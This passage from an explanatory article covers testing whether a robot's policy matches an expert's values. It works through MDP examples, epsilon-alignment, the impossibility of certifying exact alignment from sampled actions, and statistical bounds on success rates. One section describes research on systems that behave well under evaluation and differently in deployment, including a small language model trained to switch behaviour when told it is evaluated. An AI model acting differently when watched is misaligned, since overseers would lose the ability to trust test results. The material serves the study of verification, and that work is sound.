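# Testing whether a robot's policy matches an expert's: what sampled actions can show, and what other kinds of access can prove

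## What does it mean for a robot's policy to match an expert's?

Value alignment verification is the problem of finding out, with as few questions as possible, whether a trained robot acts well by a particular person's standard. Brown, Schneider and colleagues formalized the problem in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021). They wanted a short set of questions, fixed in advance, that a person could put to any robot, and they compared this to a driver's test. Most earlier work on value alignment was about training robots to behave more and more as somebody wants, and it offered no way to check whether the training had worked.

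The expert is the person whose wishes set the standard, and the tester is the person who asks the questions. Often they are the same person. How much the tester can prove depends on which questions the robot will answer. No finite number of sampled actions can prove that a robot will always act well. A robot that also discloses how it weighs outcomes against each other can sometimes pass a conclusive test, if its weights fall inside a region called the aligned reward polytope. Both results depend on what "acting well" means, and roboticists use such phrases for several different things.

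### A robot with two routes

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. A small example is a robot that starts at S and has to reach a goal G. The short route goes through a hazard H, such as a flooded stretch of floor. The long route goes through two dry places, D1 and D2. At D2 the robot may go on or stay where it is. The episode ends after G.

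A state s is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The example has five states: S, H, D1, D2 and G. An action a is something the robot can do in a state. At S it chooses between "long" and "short", at D2 it chooses between "go" and "stay", and in every other state it has only one action. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Every transition in the example is certain, though this would not be true of a real robot. The model also assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

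A policy is the rule by which the robot picks its actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability in each state on one action, while a stochastic policy can spread it over several. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a rollout is one complete run of the policy.

The reward R(s) is a number for how good or bad it is to spend one step in state s. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks future rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Here γ = 0.9, so the next step's reward is multiplied by 0.9 and the one after it by 0.81. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when a robot runs forever, as one of the robots below will.

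It is common to build the reward out of features, which are measured properties of a state, and weights, which are the numbers that price them. If φ(s) is the list of features and w the list of weights, then

R(s) = w · φ(s),

that is, multiply each feature by its weight and add up. The example has three features, dry, hazard and goal, each either 1 or 0, and S counts as dry. The expert's weights are −1 for dry, −10 for hazard and +10 for goal. Each dry step costs a little, the hazard costs a lot, and arriving is worth having. Brown and colleagues argue that a linear reward is no real restriction, because a feature can be any function of the state, however complicated, including one that a neural network has learned. That is true of the form of the reward. The harder assumption, which they call their biggest, is that the robot and the expert share the same features.

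### What a state and an action are worth

Reward describes a single step. A robot that looked no further would never enter D1, since it costs a point and gives nothing back at once. The state value Vπ(s) therefore adds up the whole future. It is the discounted total reward that the robot can expect from s onwards if it follows policy π:

Vπ(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

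The action value Qπ(s, a) is the same total when the robot's first action is a and π takes over afterwards. V∗(s) and Q∗(s, a) are the highest values that any policy can reach. They obey a pair of rules, the Bellman optimality equations, which tie each state to the ones after it:

Q∗(s, a) = R(s) + γ E[V∗(s′)], and V∗(s) = the largest Q∗(s, a) over all actions a.

An action is optimal in s if no other action in s has a higher Q∗. A policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions in every state. Several policies may be optimal, but they all have the same value.

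Using the expert's weights, we compute the values backwards from the goal. G is worth 10, so Q∗(D2, go) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Staying at D2 wastes a step, and the best next action is still to go, so Q∗(D2, stay) = −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. D1 is one dry step before D2, so it is also worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, and Q∗(S, long) = −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58. The hazard is worth −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, so Q∗(S, short) = −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.90. The expert therefore wants the robot to take the long route without waiting along the way.

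There is a second way to reach these numbers, and the exact tests rest on it. Instead of adding up rewards, add up the features that the robot meets, each with its discount. The result is the discounted feature count μπ(s, a), and because the reward is linear,

Qπ(s, a) = w · μπ(s, a).

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called such totals "feature expectations". Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, still use the same construction, with features that may depend on the action as well as the state. For the long route, the counts are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for dry, 0 for hazard and 0.729 for goal. For the short route, they are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. With the expert's weights, the long route scores −2.71 + 7.29 = 4.58 and the short route scores −1 − 9 + 8.1 = −1.90, as before.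 The counts describe only where the robot goes, so scoring the same routes with different weights only requires multiplying each count by its new weight and adding the results.

### Four robots

Suppose we test four robots. Three have their own weights, listed in the order dry, hazard, goal, and act optimally under those weights.

The careful robot has weights (−1, −5, 10). Its hazard penalty is half the expert's, but still large enough to make the long route worth more to it than the short one, 4.58 against 2.6. The hasty robot, with (−1, −1, 10), has such a small hazard penalty that it takes the short route, which is worth 6.2 to it. The loitering robot has (2, −10, 10), so it is rewarded for being dry. Staying at D2 forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 to it, against 2 + 9 = 11 for going on to the goal, so it takes the long route to D2 and stops there. The slipping robot is defined by its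 policy instead of by weights. It does what the expert would want, except that at S it takes the short route 5% of the time.

The table shows the loss from their behaviour, measured with the expert's weights. The loss in a state is V∗(s) − Vπ(s), the best attainable value minus the value that the robot's policy achieves.

| Robot | Its weights | At S | At D2 | Value from S | Largest loss in any state |
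|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | (−1, −5, 10) | long | go | 4.58 | 0 |
| Hasty | (−1, −1, 10) | short | go | −1.90 | 6.48, at S |
| Loitering | (2, −10, 10) | long | stay for ever | −10 | 18, at D2 |
| Slipping | none given | long 95%, short 5% | go | 4.26 | 0.32, at S |

Brown and colleagues call a robot rational if every action it takes is optimal under a single reward function. The careful, hasty and loitering robots are rational by construction. This is a weak condition because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal and so makes every policy rational. The slipping robot is rational even under a nonzero reward. Weights of (−1, −2.8, 10) make the two routes worth exactly 4.58 each, so any mix of the two is optimal. Assuming that a robot is rational becomes useful once the tester knows something about its reward, because the assumption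 then yields predictions about states the tester never asked about.

### Three meanings of "match"

The most literal meaning is that the robot chooses the same actions as the expert. Behaviour cloning, which Gammelli and colleagues present as one of the two main ways to learn from demonstrations, trains for this directly. It collects states together with the expert's actions in them, then adjusts the policy until a measure of the discrepancy between its actions and the expert's, such as the mean squared error, is small. The same measure can be used to test a policy. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) scores four kinds of policy by running each one as it would run on the robot and comparing its predicted actions with the demonstrated ones, over the steps that the robot would carry out before planning again. Much of the appeal of comparing actions is that nobody needs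 to know a reward function.

As a standard of good behaviour, though, matching the expert's actions is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax. If the example had a second dry route of the same length, a robot that took it would disagree with the expert at S every time and lose nothing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, says that low error on recorded actions may be a poor guide to success, partly because several actions are often valid. The standard is too lax for the loitering robot, which makes the expert's choice at S but has the largest loss of the four. Counting agreements also ignores how much harm each disagreement does, so the slipping robot's 5% looks the same whether H is a puddle or a stairwell. On a real robot, small errors also compound and carry it into states that the expert never visited, where there are no recorded actions to agree with.

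Brown and colleagues take matching to mean optimality under the expert's reward. A robot matches if, in every state, it takes only actions that are best by the expert's weights. It need not choose the same action as the expert when several are tied for best, and it need not share the expert's weights. The careful robot has the wrong weight for the hazard and still behaves perfectly. Doubling all of a robot's weights would not change its choices either, and in general infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy, so a tester who finds that a robot's weights differ from the expert's has not yet found a fault. The standard also doesn't depend on the expert's own conduct, so it stays the same even if the expert sometimes blunders into the water.

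Abbeel and Ng aimed at something else again, which is performing as well as the expert on the task. They wanted a robot that watches an expert and ends up with a policy whose expected total, under the expert's unknown reward, comes within ε (a small number) of the expert's own. They suppose only that the expert is trying to maximise that reward, "without necessarily succeeding", so a robot can equal a mediocre expert in this sense and fall well short of the optimum. Their central step is short. Let μ(π) and μ_E be the feature counts of the robot and the expert from the start of the task. If the two lists lie within distance ε of each other, and the weights, seen as an arrow, have length at most 1, then

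|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The robot performs nearly as well as the expert, and nobody has had to find out what w is.

Close feature counts guarantee a small loss only if the length of w is limited. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) shows that a policy can come within ε of the expert's feature counts and still perform far worse than the expert if the features are on a different scale from the one the method assumes. The slipping robot's counts from S are just under 0.1 away from those of an expert who always takes the long route. The expert's weights have length about 14, so the inequality guarantees a loss of no more than about 1.4, and the true loss is 0.32. If the expert's weight for the hazard were −1,000 instead of −10, the robot's behavior and the distance between the counts would stay the same, but the loss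 would be about 45.

On physical robots, task performance usually means a success rate, the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task. A success rate is a crude reward function, and it may not be the expert's. If success means reaching G, whether the robot goes through the water doesn't count, so the hasty robot gets a perfect score, and it reaches G faster than the expert would. The slipping robot also succeeds every time, and only the loitering robot fails.

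Performance from the start of a task also leaves out the states that the policy would never reach from there. Suppose an expert really does have the hasty robot's weights, so that the short route is the right one, and a robot takes that route but would loiter at D2. This robot is optimal from S, but it loses 18 if somebody moves it to D2.

### Alignment up to epsilon

That last robot is the reason why the definition of Brown and colleagues covers every state. A policy π is epsilon-value aligned, for a chosen tolerance ε, if

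V∗(s) − Vπ(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

with both values computed from the expert's reward. Exact alignment is the case ε = 0, and it coincides with optimality under the expert's reward. The careful robot is exactly aligned. The slipping robot is aligned for ε = 0.5 and misaligned for ε = 0.3. The loitering robot loses 14.58 from S and 18 from D2, so a tolerance of 15 would excuse its behaviour at the start and still leave it misaligned.

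The tolerance ε is in the units of the expert's reward. Multiplying all the expert's weights by ten multiplies every loss by ten, so a tolerance of 0.5 means nothing without the weights. The tolerance also bounds only the average loss. The slipping robot's average of 0.32 comes from nineteen runs in twenty with no loss and one with a loss of 6.48. An expert who cannot accept a single trip through the hazard should set ε to zero or give the hazard a far heavier weight, because a small ε can still allow occasional trips.

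### The tester's problem

A query is one question to the robot. The table lists the kinds of answer a tester might be able to get, with examples from the careful robot.

| Kind of access | What the tester asks for | The careful robot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled actions | one action in a given state | at S: long |
| Action probabilities | π(a \| s) in one state, or in all of them | at S: long 100%, short 0% |
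| Reward weights | the robot's own w | (−1, −5, 10) |
| Rewards | R(s) in a given state | at H: −5 |
| Values | V∗(s) or Q∗(s, a) under the robot's own reward | for the short route from S: 2.6 |
| Preferences | the better of two trajectories | the long route over the short |

Brown and colleagues call a robot explicit if it can report its rewards or values, and implicit if it can only act or state preferences. They sort experts the same way. A sampled action is part of the behaviour being tested, but reports of weights, rewards, values and preferences are useful only if they accurately describe what drives the robot.

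A test T is a set of queries with a rule for what counts as passing. It can go wrong in two ways: a misaligned robot passes (a false positive), or an aligned one fails (a false negative). The tester fixes a limit on the chance of each, δ_fp and δ_fn, and a set Π of policies that the test has to cope with. The test-design problem is then to find the smallest T such that, for every policy π in Π,

- if V∗(s) − Vπ(s) > ε in at least one state s, then π passes T with probability at most δ_fp;
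- if V∗(s) − Vπ(s) ≤ ε in every state s, then π fails T with probability at most δ_fn.

Brown and colleagues put "for every state" in front of both conditions together. Taken literally, that wording is impossible to satisfy. The loitering robot loses 18 at D2 and nothing at H, so the test would have to fail it almost always because of D2 and pass it almost always because of H. The version above follows their own definition of alignment, under which one bad state is enough to make a robot misaligned.

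Testing whether a robot's policy matches an expert's is a narrower problem than policy evaluation, which estimates how much reward the robot would collect under the expert's reward function, or inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from behaviour. A verification test only has to return yes or no, and the hope is that this takes fewer queries. Passing an exact test proves alignment. Passing an approximate test bounds the loss or the chance of error, while passing a heuristic test provides evidence without a proven bound.

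The limits δ_fp and δ_fn apply to each policy in Π separately, however rare that kind of robot is, so the choice of Π can determine how hard the problem is. Suppose that the tester can ask only for actions, wants exact alignment, and knows that the robot is careful, hasty or loitering. One question is not enough, because the loitering robot passes at S and the hasty robot passes at D2. Asking one question at each place distinguishes all three without error. But if Π also includes the slipping robot, which is misaligned at ε = 0, that robot passes the same two questions 95 times in 100.

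## Why can no finite number of sampled actions prove that a robot is aligned?

The slipping robot takes the long route at S 95% of the time and the route through the hazard the other 5%. If a tester asks n times what it would do at S, and the robot draws each answer independently, it gives the expert's answer every time with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability is about 60% for ten questions, 8% for fifty and 0.6% for a hundred, and it never reaches zero. Even a hundred answers that match the expert's therefore don't prove that a robot is aligned, because this robot sometimes gives them too and is not exactly aligned.

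Brown and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Proposition 1. If a tester can only sample or observe the actions of a black-box policy, one whose workings are hidden, no finite number of queries can verify exact alignment. This holds even in a problem with finitely many states and actions.

### The proof

The proof uses a robot that picks its actions uniformly at random. Suppose at least one action in state s is suboptimal under the expert's reward, and let q be the probability that the robot picks an optimal action there. The robot has some chance of picking the suboptimal action, so q is below 1 and the robot is misaligned. Every state has at least one optimal action, so q is above 0. The robot then picks n optimal actions in a row with probability qⁿ, which is positive for every finite n. If the tester samples actions in several states, the probability that all of them are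 optimal is a product of such positive numbers, so it is also positive. A misaligned robot therefore has some chance of picking only optimal actions in any finite sample, so the false positive rate cannot be zero.

The proof requires at least one state with a suboptimal action, which any task worth testing has. The published version assumes only that the reward is not the same in every state, which is not quite enough. If the short route and the option of staying at D2 were removed from the example, the rewards would still differ between states, but the robot would have no choices to make. Every policy would then be optimal, and the tester would not need to ask any questions.

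A uniformly random robot is easy to catch in practice, since it passes ten questions at S only once in 1,024 attempts. But the argument also works with a much better robot, one that follows a perfectly aligned policy except that it slips in state s with probability η. Its answers to n questions match the aligned policy's with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ, and η can be arbitrarily small. A robot that slips once in a million choices passes a thousand questions 99.9% of the time. So for any number of questions fixed in advance, some misaligned robots pass almost as often as aligned ones, and even a tester who accepts a moderate risk of error cannot certify exact alignment. Allowing a tolerance ε above zero makes certification easier, because a robot that loses more than ε cannot slip arbitrarily rarely, so a count of good answers can limit the chance of error.

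Policies that choose actions partly at random are common on current robots. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes models that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. The flow-based models start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short sequence of actions, so the same image can lead to different movements.

People who test software and hardware have the same trouble with systems that behave differently from run to run. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) points out that they may have to run the same test several times. To set the number of runs, *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021) adopts the common "complete testing assumption" that the system shows every behaviour it is capable of within a known number k of repetitions. If this held for robots, sampling k actions in each state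 would settle whether a robot is aligned. Strictly speaking, it is false for a robot that draws its actions independently, because any action with a probability below 1 may not appear in k samples.

A weaker assumption is a known lower limit on how rare a behaviour can be. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study the reverse of the tester's problem, where the policy is fixed and the environment's transition probabilities are hidden. Without further information, samples cannot certify that the policy reaches its target with probability 1, because progress may depend on a transition so rare that no number of samples based on the size of the problem is sure to reveal it. Samples can certify this with high confidence if there is a known minimum for every nonzero transition probability. Similarly, if the tester knew that every action the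 robot might take had a probability of at least 5%, a hundred good answers at S would make a hidden slip very unlikely, though still possible.

### Policies that never randomise

Proposition 1 relies on the possibility that the policy chooses actions at random. If the tester knows that the policy is deterministic and that there are finitely many states, sampling one action in each state that has a suboptimal action gives an exact test. In the example, those states are S and D2.

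A pass proves alignment because the robot's value Vπ must then equal V∗ in every state. If the robot's action is optimal in every state, then V∗(s) = R(s) + γ E[V∗(s′)] holds everywhere when the robot's own action determines s′. Vπ has to satisfy the same equations, and with γ below 1 they have only one solution.

The tester cannot skip any of these states. A robot could take the wrong action only in the skipped state, and its actions in all the tested states would still match an aligned robot's. The number of tests needed is therefore the number of states in which something can go wrong, which quickly becomes unmanageable. A robot whose state consists of ten readings with ten possible values each has ten billion states.

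A tester can ask fewer questions by asking only about states that the robot will reach. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, do this for language models that choose actions in small simulated tasks, such as driving a taxi on a grid. Their tool begins at the start state, prompts the model for an action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats until no new states appear. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the policy meets a stated requirement over the whole task. This certifies the policy only from the start state. In the example, the hasty robot never reaches D1 or D2, so the tool would not check its actions there. The models would normally randomise their answers, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds to make the same prompt always produce the same answer, and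 the result holds only for the model with those seeds.

Mistakes in a few states can make an otherwise optimal policy fail. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small neural networks and then checked the resulting policies exhaustively. One network drove a taxi that had to finish two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. It chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. A tester who checked its actions in fifty random states would have seen no mistake about 45% of the time. Two other networks, which only had to finish both jobs, chose an optimal action in just 39% of the states but still finished with certainty, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome.

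In the same experiments, a check missed errors that lay just past its end. Six networks written for two jobs completed both with probability 1. When Gross gave the unchanged networks a third job, four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two failed in states that come after the second job, which the original check did not reach.

Even the exhaustive test assumes that the robot doesn't change during the test, which is false if it keeps learning between questions. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) lists this assumption among the classical hypotheses of testing, calls it strong, and notes that methods need it to reach a conclusion after finitely many experiments.

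### Reading the probabilities

A tester who can read π(a | s) directly doesn't have to wait for a rare action to happen. Reading the slipping robot's probabilities for S once reveals an action that a hundred samples might miss. For finite problems, Brown and colleagues give the exact check: in every state, each action with a probability above zero must be optimal under the expert's reward. This takes one reading per state, no fewer than the test for deterministic policies, but it works for policies that randomise.

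A tester who also knows the transition probabilities can compute the loss, such as the slipping robot's 0.32. Many neural-network policies choose actions with a softmax, a function that gives every action a nonzero probability. However good such a policy is, it fails the exact check in any state with a suboptimal action, so it is more useful to check whether its loss stays below ε.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, did this kind of calculation for trained policies, using safety requirements instead of an expert's reward. They weight each transition by the probability of the action that causes it. If an action has probability 0.3 and then leads to a state with probability 0.2, it adds 0.06 to the chance of reaching that state. They compared this with a shortcut that follows only the most likely action in each state.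 In a climbing game where the player must avoid falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 and the full calculation gave 1. The requirement had no time limit, so even a small chance of a collision at each stage could add up to certainty. In two other games both methods gave the same result, so the most likely actions are sometimes a fair guide, but a tester cannot know this without doing the full calculation. For the climbing game, that took about 22 minutes, compared with two and a half for the shortcut.

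The probabilities are often unavailable. Gross and colleagues had to fix the seeds because the software running their language models did not disclose the probabilities. With flow-based robot policies, part of the difficulty is calculating them, because the noise passes through many refinement steps before it becomes an action. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a known amount of Gaussian noise at each step, so the probability density of each step can be calculated. The added noise changes the policy, so the density describes the robot only if the robot also runs with that noise, as the policy does in all of the paper's evaluations.

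### Continuous states

Most physical robots have positions, angles and speeds that vary continuously, so they have infinitely many possible states. A tester can't ask a question or read the probabilities in every one. Without some assumption about what happens between the tested points, a policy can do anything there.

The usual assumption is Lipschitz continuity, a form of smoothness in which a quantity changes by at most L times the distance between two states, for a known L. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, explains how this turns finitely many samples into a guarantee for a whole region. Suppose a safety measure must stay at or below zero. If it is −Lr or lower at some point, it cannot rise above zero anywhere within distance r of that point. If every state in the region is within r of such a point, the measure stays at or below zero throughout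 the region.

Applied to alignment, this gives only an approximate result. For a deterministic robot, let g(s) = V∗(s) − Q∗(s, π(s)) be the value lost by its choice in state s if it acts optimally afterwards. An optimal answer means g = 0, which leaves no margin to guarantee that the robot's choices in nearby states are also optimal. But if g is Lipschitz with constant L, and every state lies within r of a state where the robot answered optimally, then g is at most Lr everywhere. The robot's total discounted loss is then at most Lr / (1 − γ), or 10Lr when γ = 0.9. The test's error tolerance ε therefore shrinks as the tested points move closer together.

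This approach also needs many samples. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives a required number that grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. A grid with ten points per dimension needs 100 points for two dimensions and a hundred trillion for the 14 positions and speeds of a seven-jointed arm. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) reduces the number by sampling densely only in the regions that need it. A more basic problem is that the guarantee needs an upper bound on L, while estimating L from pairs of sampled states, which the barrier function paper suggests as a simple approach, produces a lower bound. A policy that swerves left on one side of a threshold and right on the other may not be smooth at all.

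### Robots that behave differently during a test

So far we have assumed that the robot responds to a test question as it would to the same situation at work. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what happens without that assumption. The paper is mainly about language models, but its theorem covers any system that receives observations and acts on them.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that the system can respond to some signal correlated with being evaluated, and that two of the systems the evaluator has to consider act identically in all the evaluated situations but differently elsewhere. No test based on behaviour in those situations can tell these two apart, because policies that give every action the same probability throughout the evaluation also give every possible test record the same probability.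 The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, so the substantive question is whether such pairs exist among real systems. To show that they can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to switch its behaviour according to an explicit statement that it was being evaluated.

In an example closer to robotics from the same paper, simulated agents have to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in every test layout. One agent is designed to always avoid the lava. The other is designed to avoid it when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise take a risky shortcut. Each agent failed about 0.01% of the time in 100,000 simulated test runs. When only half of the layouts had guardrails, the first failed 0.02% of the time and the second 48%. Santos-Grueiro specified both agents by hand, so the results illustrate the mechanism but aren't evidence of how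 often trained robots behave this way.

This problem is worse than the one in Proposition 1 in one respect, because the slipping robot's chance of passing falls with every question, while the guardrail agent's stays equal to the safe agent's however long the test goes on. Knowing that the policy is deterministic doesn't help, and neither does reading its action probabilities only in test conditions. If the signal is part of what the robot observes, we can treat this as a special case of the untested state, because "S with a tester present" and "S with nobody watching" are then two states, and the tester can ask only in the first.

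A robot can behave differently in tests and in deployment without intending to deceive anyone. It may have learned to rely on the laboratory's lighting or floor markings, and Santos-Grueiro notes that within the test this fragility looks the same as a policy that switches objectives. The paper also shows that the less a system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test, the less its behaviour can differ between test and deployment, which is a reason to make tests resemble ordinary work. The theorem might not apply to a class of policies too restricted to represent the signal that distinguishes test from deployment.

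Santos-Grueiro considers behavioural tests indispensable for assessing capabilities and for screening out clearly incompetent systems, but argues that good results under test conditions do not prove how a system will behave under all other conditions.

### What a single action can prove

A single sampled action can be enough to prove that a robot is misaligned. Suppose the tester sees the robot take a suboptimal action a in state s. The robot's policy must then choose a with some probability p > 0. The policy's value in s is an average over its actions, none of which can be worth more than V∗(s), so its loss in s is at least p × (V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a)). This bound is positive, so the robot is not exactly aligned. The argument holds for any policy, random or not, as long as the tester has the expert's values right.

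The size of the misalignment depends on p, which a single observation does not reveal. If the tester sees the slipping robot take the short route once, the robot fails for ε = 0 but may still be aligned for ε = 0.5, as in fact it is. For a deterministic policy p is 1, so the same observation from the hasty robot proves its whole loss of 6.48 at S. At D2, one "stay" from a deterministic robot proves a loss of at least 8 − 6.2 = 1.8 by this formula. But staying leads back to D2, where a deterministic robot will stay again, so the tester can conclude that the loss is the full 18.

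## What can sampled behaviour certify if some chance of error is allowed?

Proposition 1 rules out certainty, but a tester who accepts a small risk of passing a bad robot can still learn a good deal from sampled actions. A robot that picks a suboptimal action in state s with probability p gives n faultless answers in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below δ, the tester needs

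n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

For a single state and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), the formula gives 59 answers for an error rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. For small p the result is close to 3/p, so cutting the tolerated error rate by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many answers.

The 95% means that a robot that errs at least 1% of the time will fail the 299-question test at least 95% of the time. It isn't the probability that a robot that passed is good, which also depends on how common bad robots are among those tested. For example, if every robot tested errs 1% of the time, then every robot that passes does too.

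### From error rates to lost value

The tolerance ε is an amount of lost value, so the tester has to convert error rates into value. The performance difference lemma does this. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). Let g(s, a) = V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a) again be the value lost by a single action. Then

V∗(s₀) − Vπ(s₀) = E[ g(s₀, a₀) + γg(s₁, a₁) + γ²g(s₂, a₂) + … ],

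where the states and actions are the ones in the robot's own run. The total loss is the discounted sum of the losses from the single actions.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves this for the discounted case by cancelling terms. On average, g(sₜ, aₜ) equals V∗(sₜ) − R(sₜ) − γV∗(sₜ₊₁). If we multiply each of these by γᵗ and add them up, every V∗ term after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves V∗(s₀) minus the sum of the run's discounted rewards, and that sum averages to Vπ(s₀).

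In the example, taking the short route at S loses 6.48, so a robot that takes it with probability p and does everything else optimally loses 6.48p from S. To keep this loss to at most 0.5, the error rate p must be at most 7.7%, and the formula gives 38 as the number of faultless answers needed.

A robot that stays at D2 with probability q may do so repeatedly. Each stay loses 1.8, and the losses add up to 1.8q / (1 − 0.9q), which equals the loitering robot's 18 when q = 1. Keeping this below 0.5 requires q below 22%, which takes 12 faultless answers to certify. So a tester can ask 38 questions at S and 12 at D2, and pass the robot only if all 50 answers are optimal. Any policy that loses more than 0.5 from any state passes this test at most 5% of the time. Dividing its errors between S and D2 doesn't help a bad robot pass, because every combination that loses more than 0.5 is at least as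 easy to catch.

However, the test can reject an aligned robot most of the time. The slipping robot is aligned for ε = 0.5, but it gives 38 faultless answers only 14% of the time. A tester who also wants few false negatives has to allow some errors and ask many more questions.

### More states

In a larger task, the tester may not be able to work out how errors in different states combine, but a cruder argument still works. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1 / (1 − γ), so a robot that loses more than ε from some starting state must have at least one state where its average loss from a single action exceeds ε(1 − γ). If no single action can lose more than g_max, the robot errs in that state with probability above ε(1 − γ) / g_max. So the tester only needs to ask enough questions in every state to rule out an error rate that high.

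For ε = 0.5 in the example, the tester must rule out an error rate of 0.77%, which takes 387 answers in each state. S and D2 together need 774 answers, compared with fifty when the tester uses the layout of the task. The number of answers grows in proportion to the number of states, so a grid of 100 by 100 squares would need 3.87 million. Even a robot that errs once in 100,000 answers would almost certainly fail a test of that length.

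The tester can avoid this growth by using the lemma, because it weights each state by how often the robot visits it. The tester starts the robot at S, stops the run with probability 1 − γ (here 10%) before each action, and checks whether the action at the stopping point is optimal. The average loss at the stopping points, multiplied by ten, is the robot's loss from S. So if the robot's action is optimal at all of 387 stopping points, the tester can certify a loss of at most 0.5 from S, however many states there are. This only works if the tester knows the best action wherever a run stops, and it doesn't certify anything about states that the robot doesn't reach from S.

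### Counting successful runs

Most tests of physical robots are simpler. The tester lets the robot finish the task and records success or failure, which doesn't require knowing the best action in any state. The usual way to turn the number of successes into a guarantee is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For x successes in n runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound is the smallest success rate that would give at least a 5% chance of x or more successes. If all n runs succeed, the bound is the rate θ for which θⁿ = 0.05. Twenty successes in twenty runs give a bound of 86%, and 59 in 59 give 95%.

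*Physical AI* gives a lower bound of 83.2% for the same twenty successes because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. The uncertainty is much larger with fewer runs or some failures. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, estimates that at a success rate near 50%, the uncertainty is about ±30 percentage points for ten runs and ±10 for a hundred.

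*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson bound holds for any number of runs. The bound exceeds the robot's true success rate θ only when the robot succeeds so many times that a robot with rate θ would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least as many times. So the bound is wrong less than 5% of the time. It is usually somewhat too cautious because the number of successes must be a whole number.

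Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, removed this excess caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. The resulting bound has exactly the stated confidence and is as tight as such a bound can be. Because of the random number, two testers with identical results can report slightly different bounds.

They tried it on a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. When the other objects on the table were not red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, which gave a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. When another red object was in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, which gave a lower bound of 3.5%. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the robot in the first setting but not in the second.

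A tester with a reward function can also bound the average return, the discounted total reward of a run. If returns always lie between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality says that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true average is at least

(observed average) − (b − a) √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

This can take many runs. Returns from S in the example lie between −10 and 4.58, so the tester would need 1,274 perfect runs to certify a loss of at most 0.5 from S. A tester who uses the 38 answers at S and 12 at D2 can certify more, because she knows how much each mistake would lower the return. Vincent and colleagues also bound the whole distribution of returns, which gives an upper limit on how often very bad runs occur.

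### Black-box policies under noise

A buyer often has to judge a policy without seeing how the seller trained it or what reward was used. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for such buyers. The buyer defines success and sets a limit on unsafe behaviour. A run fails if it doesn't succeed or if it exceeds the limit, and the policy passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%.

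They trained twelve policies, one for each combination of four learning algorithms and three simulated tasks, and ran each policy 10,000 times in every condition. Without added noise, two of the twelve passed. In a driving task, one policy reached the goal in all 10,000 runs but broke the safety limit in 19.5% of them. Another policy failed in 4.60% of its runs, below the 5% limit, but did not pass because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%.

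One policy for a navigation task still passed when noise was added to its actions, but it failed in 39% of runs when noise was added to its observations, at the lower of the two levels tested. The bounds on average reward were much less informative. For the same policy without noise, the observed average was 21.7 and the lower bound was −278. The formula for the bound multiplies by the range of possible rewards, and a gap of about 300 after 10,000 runs implies an assumed range of about 20,000.

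GS and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence:

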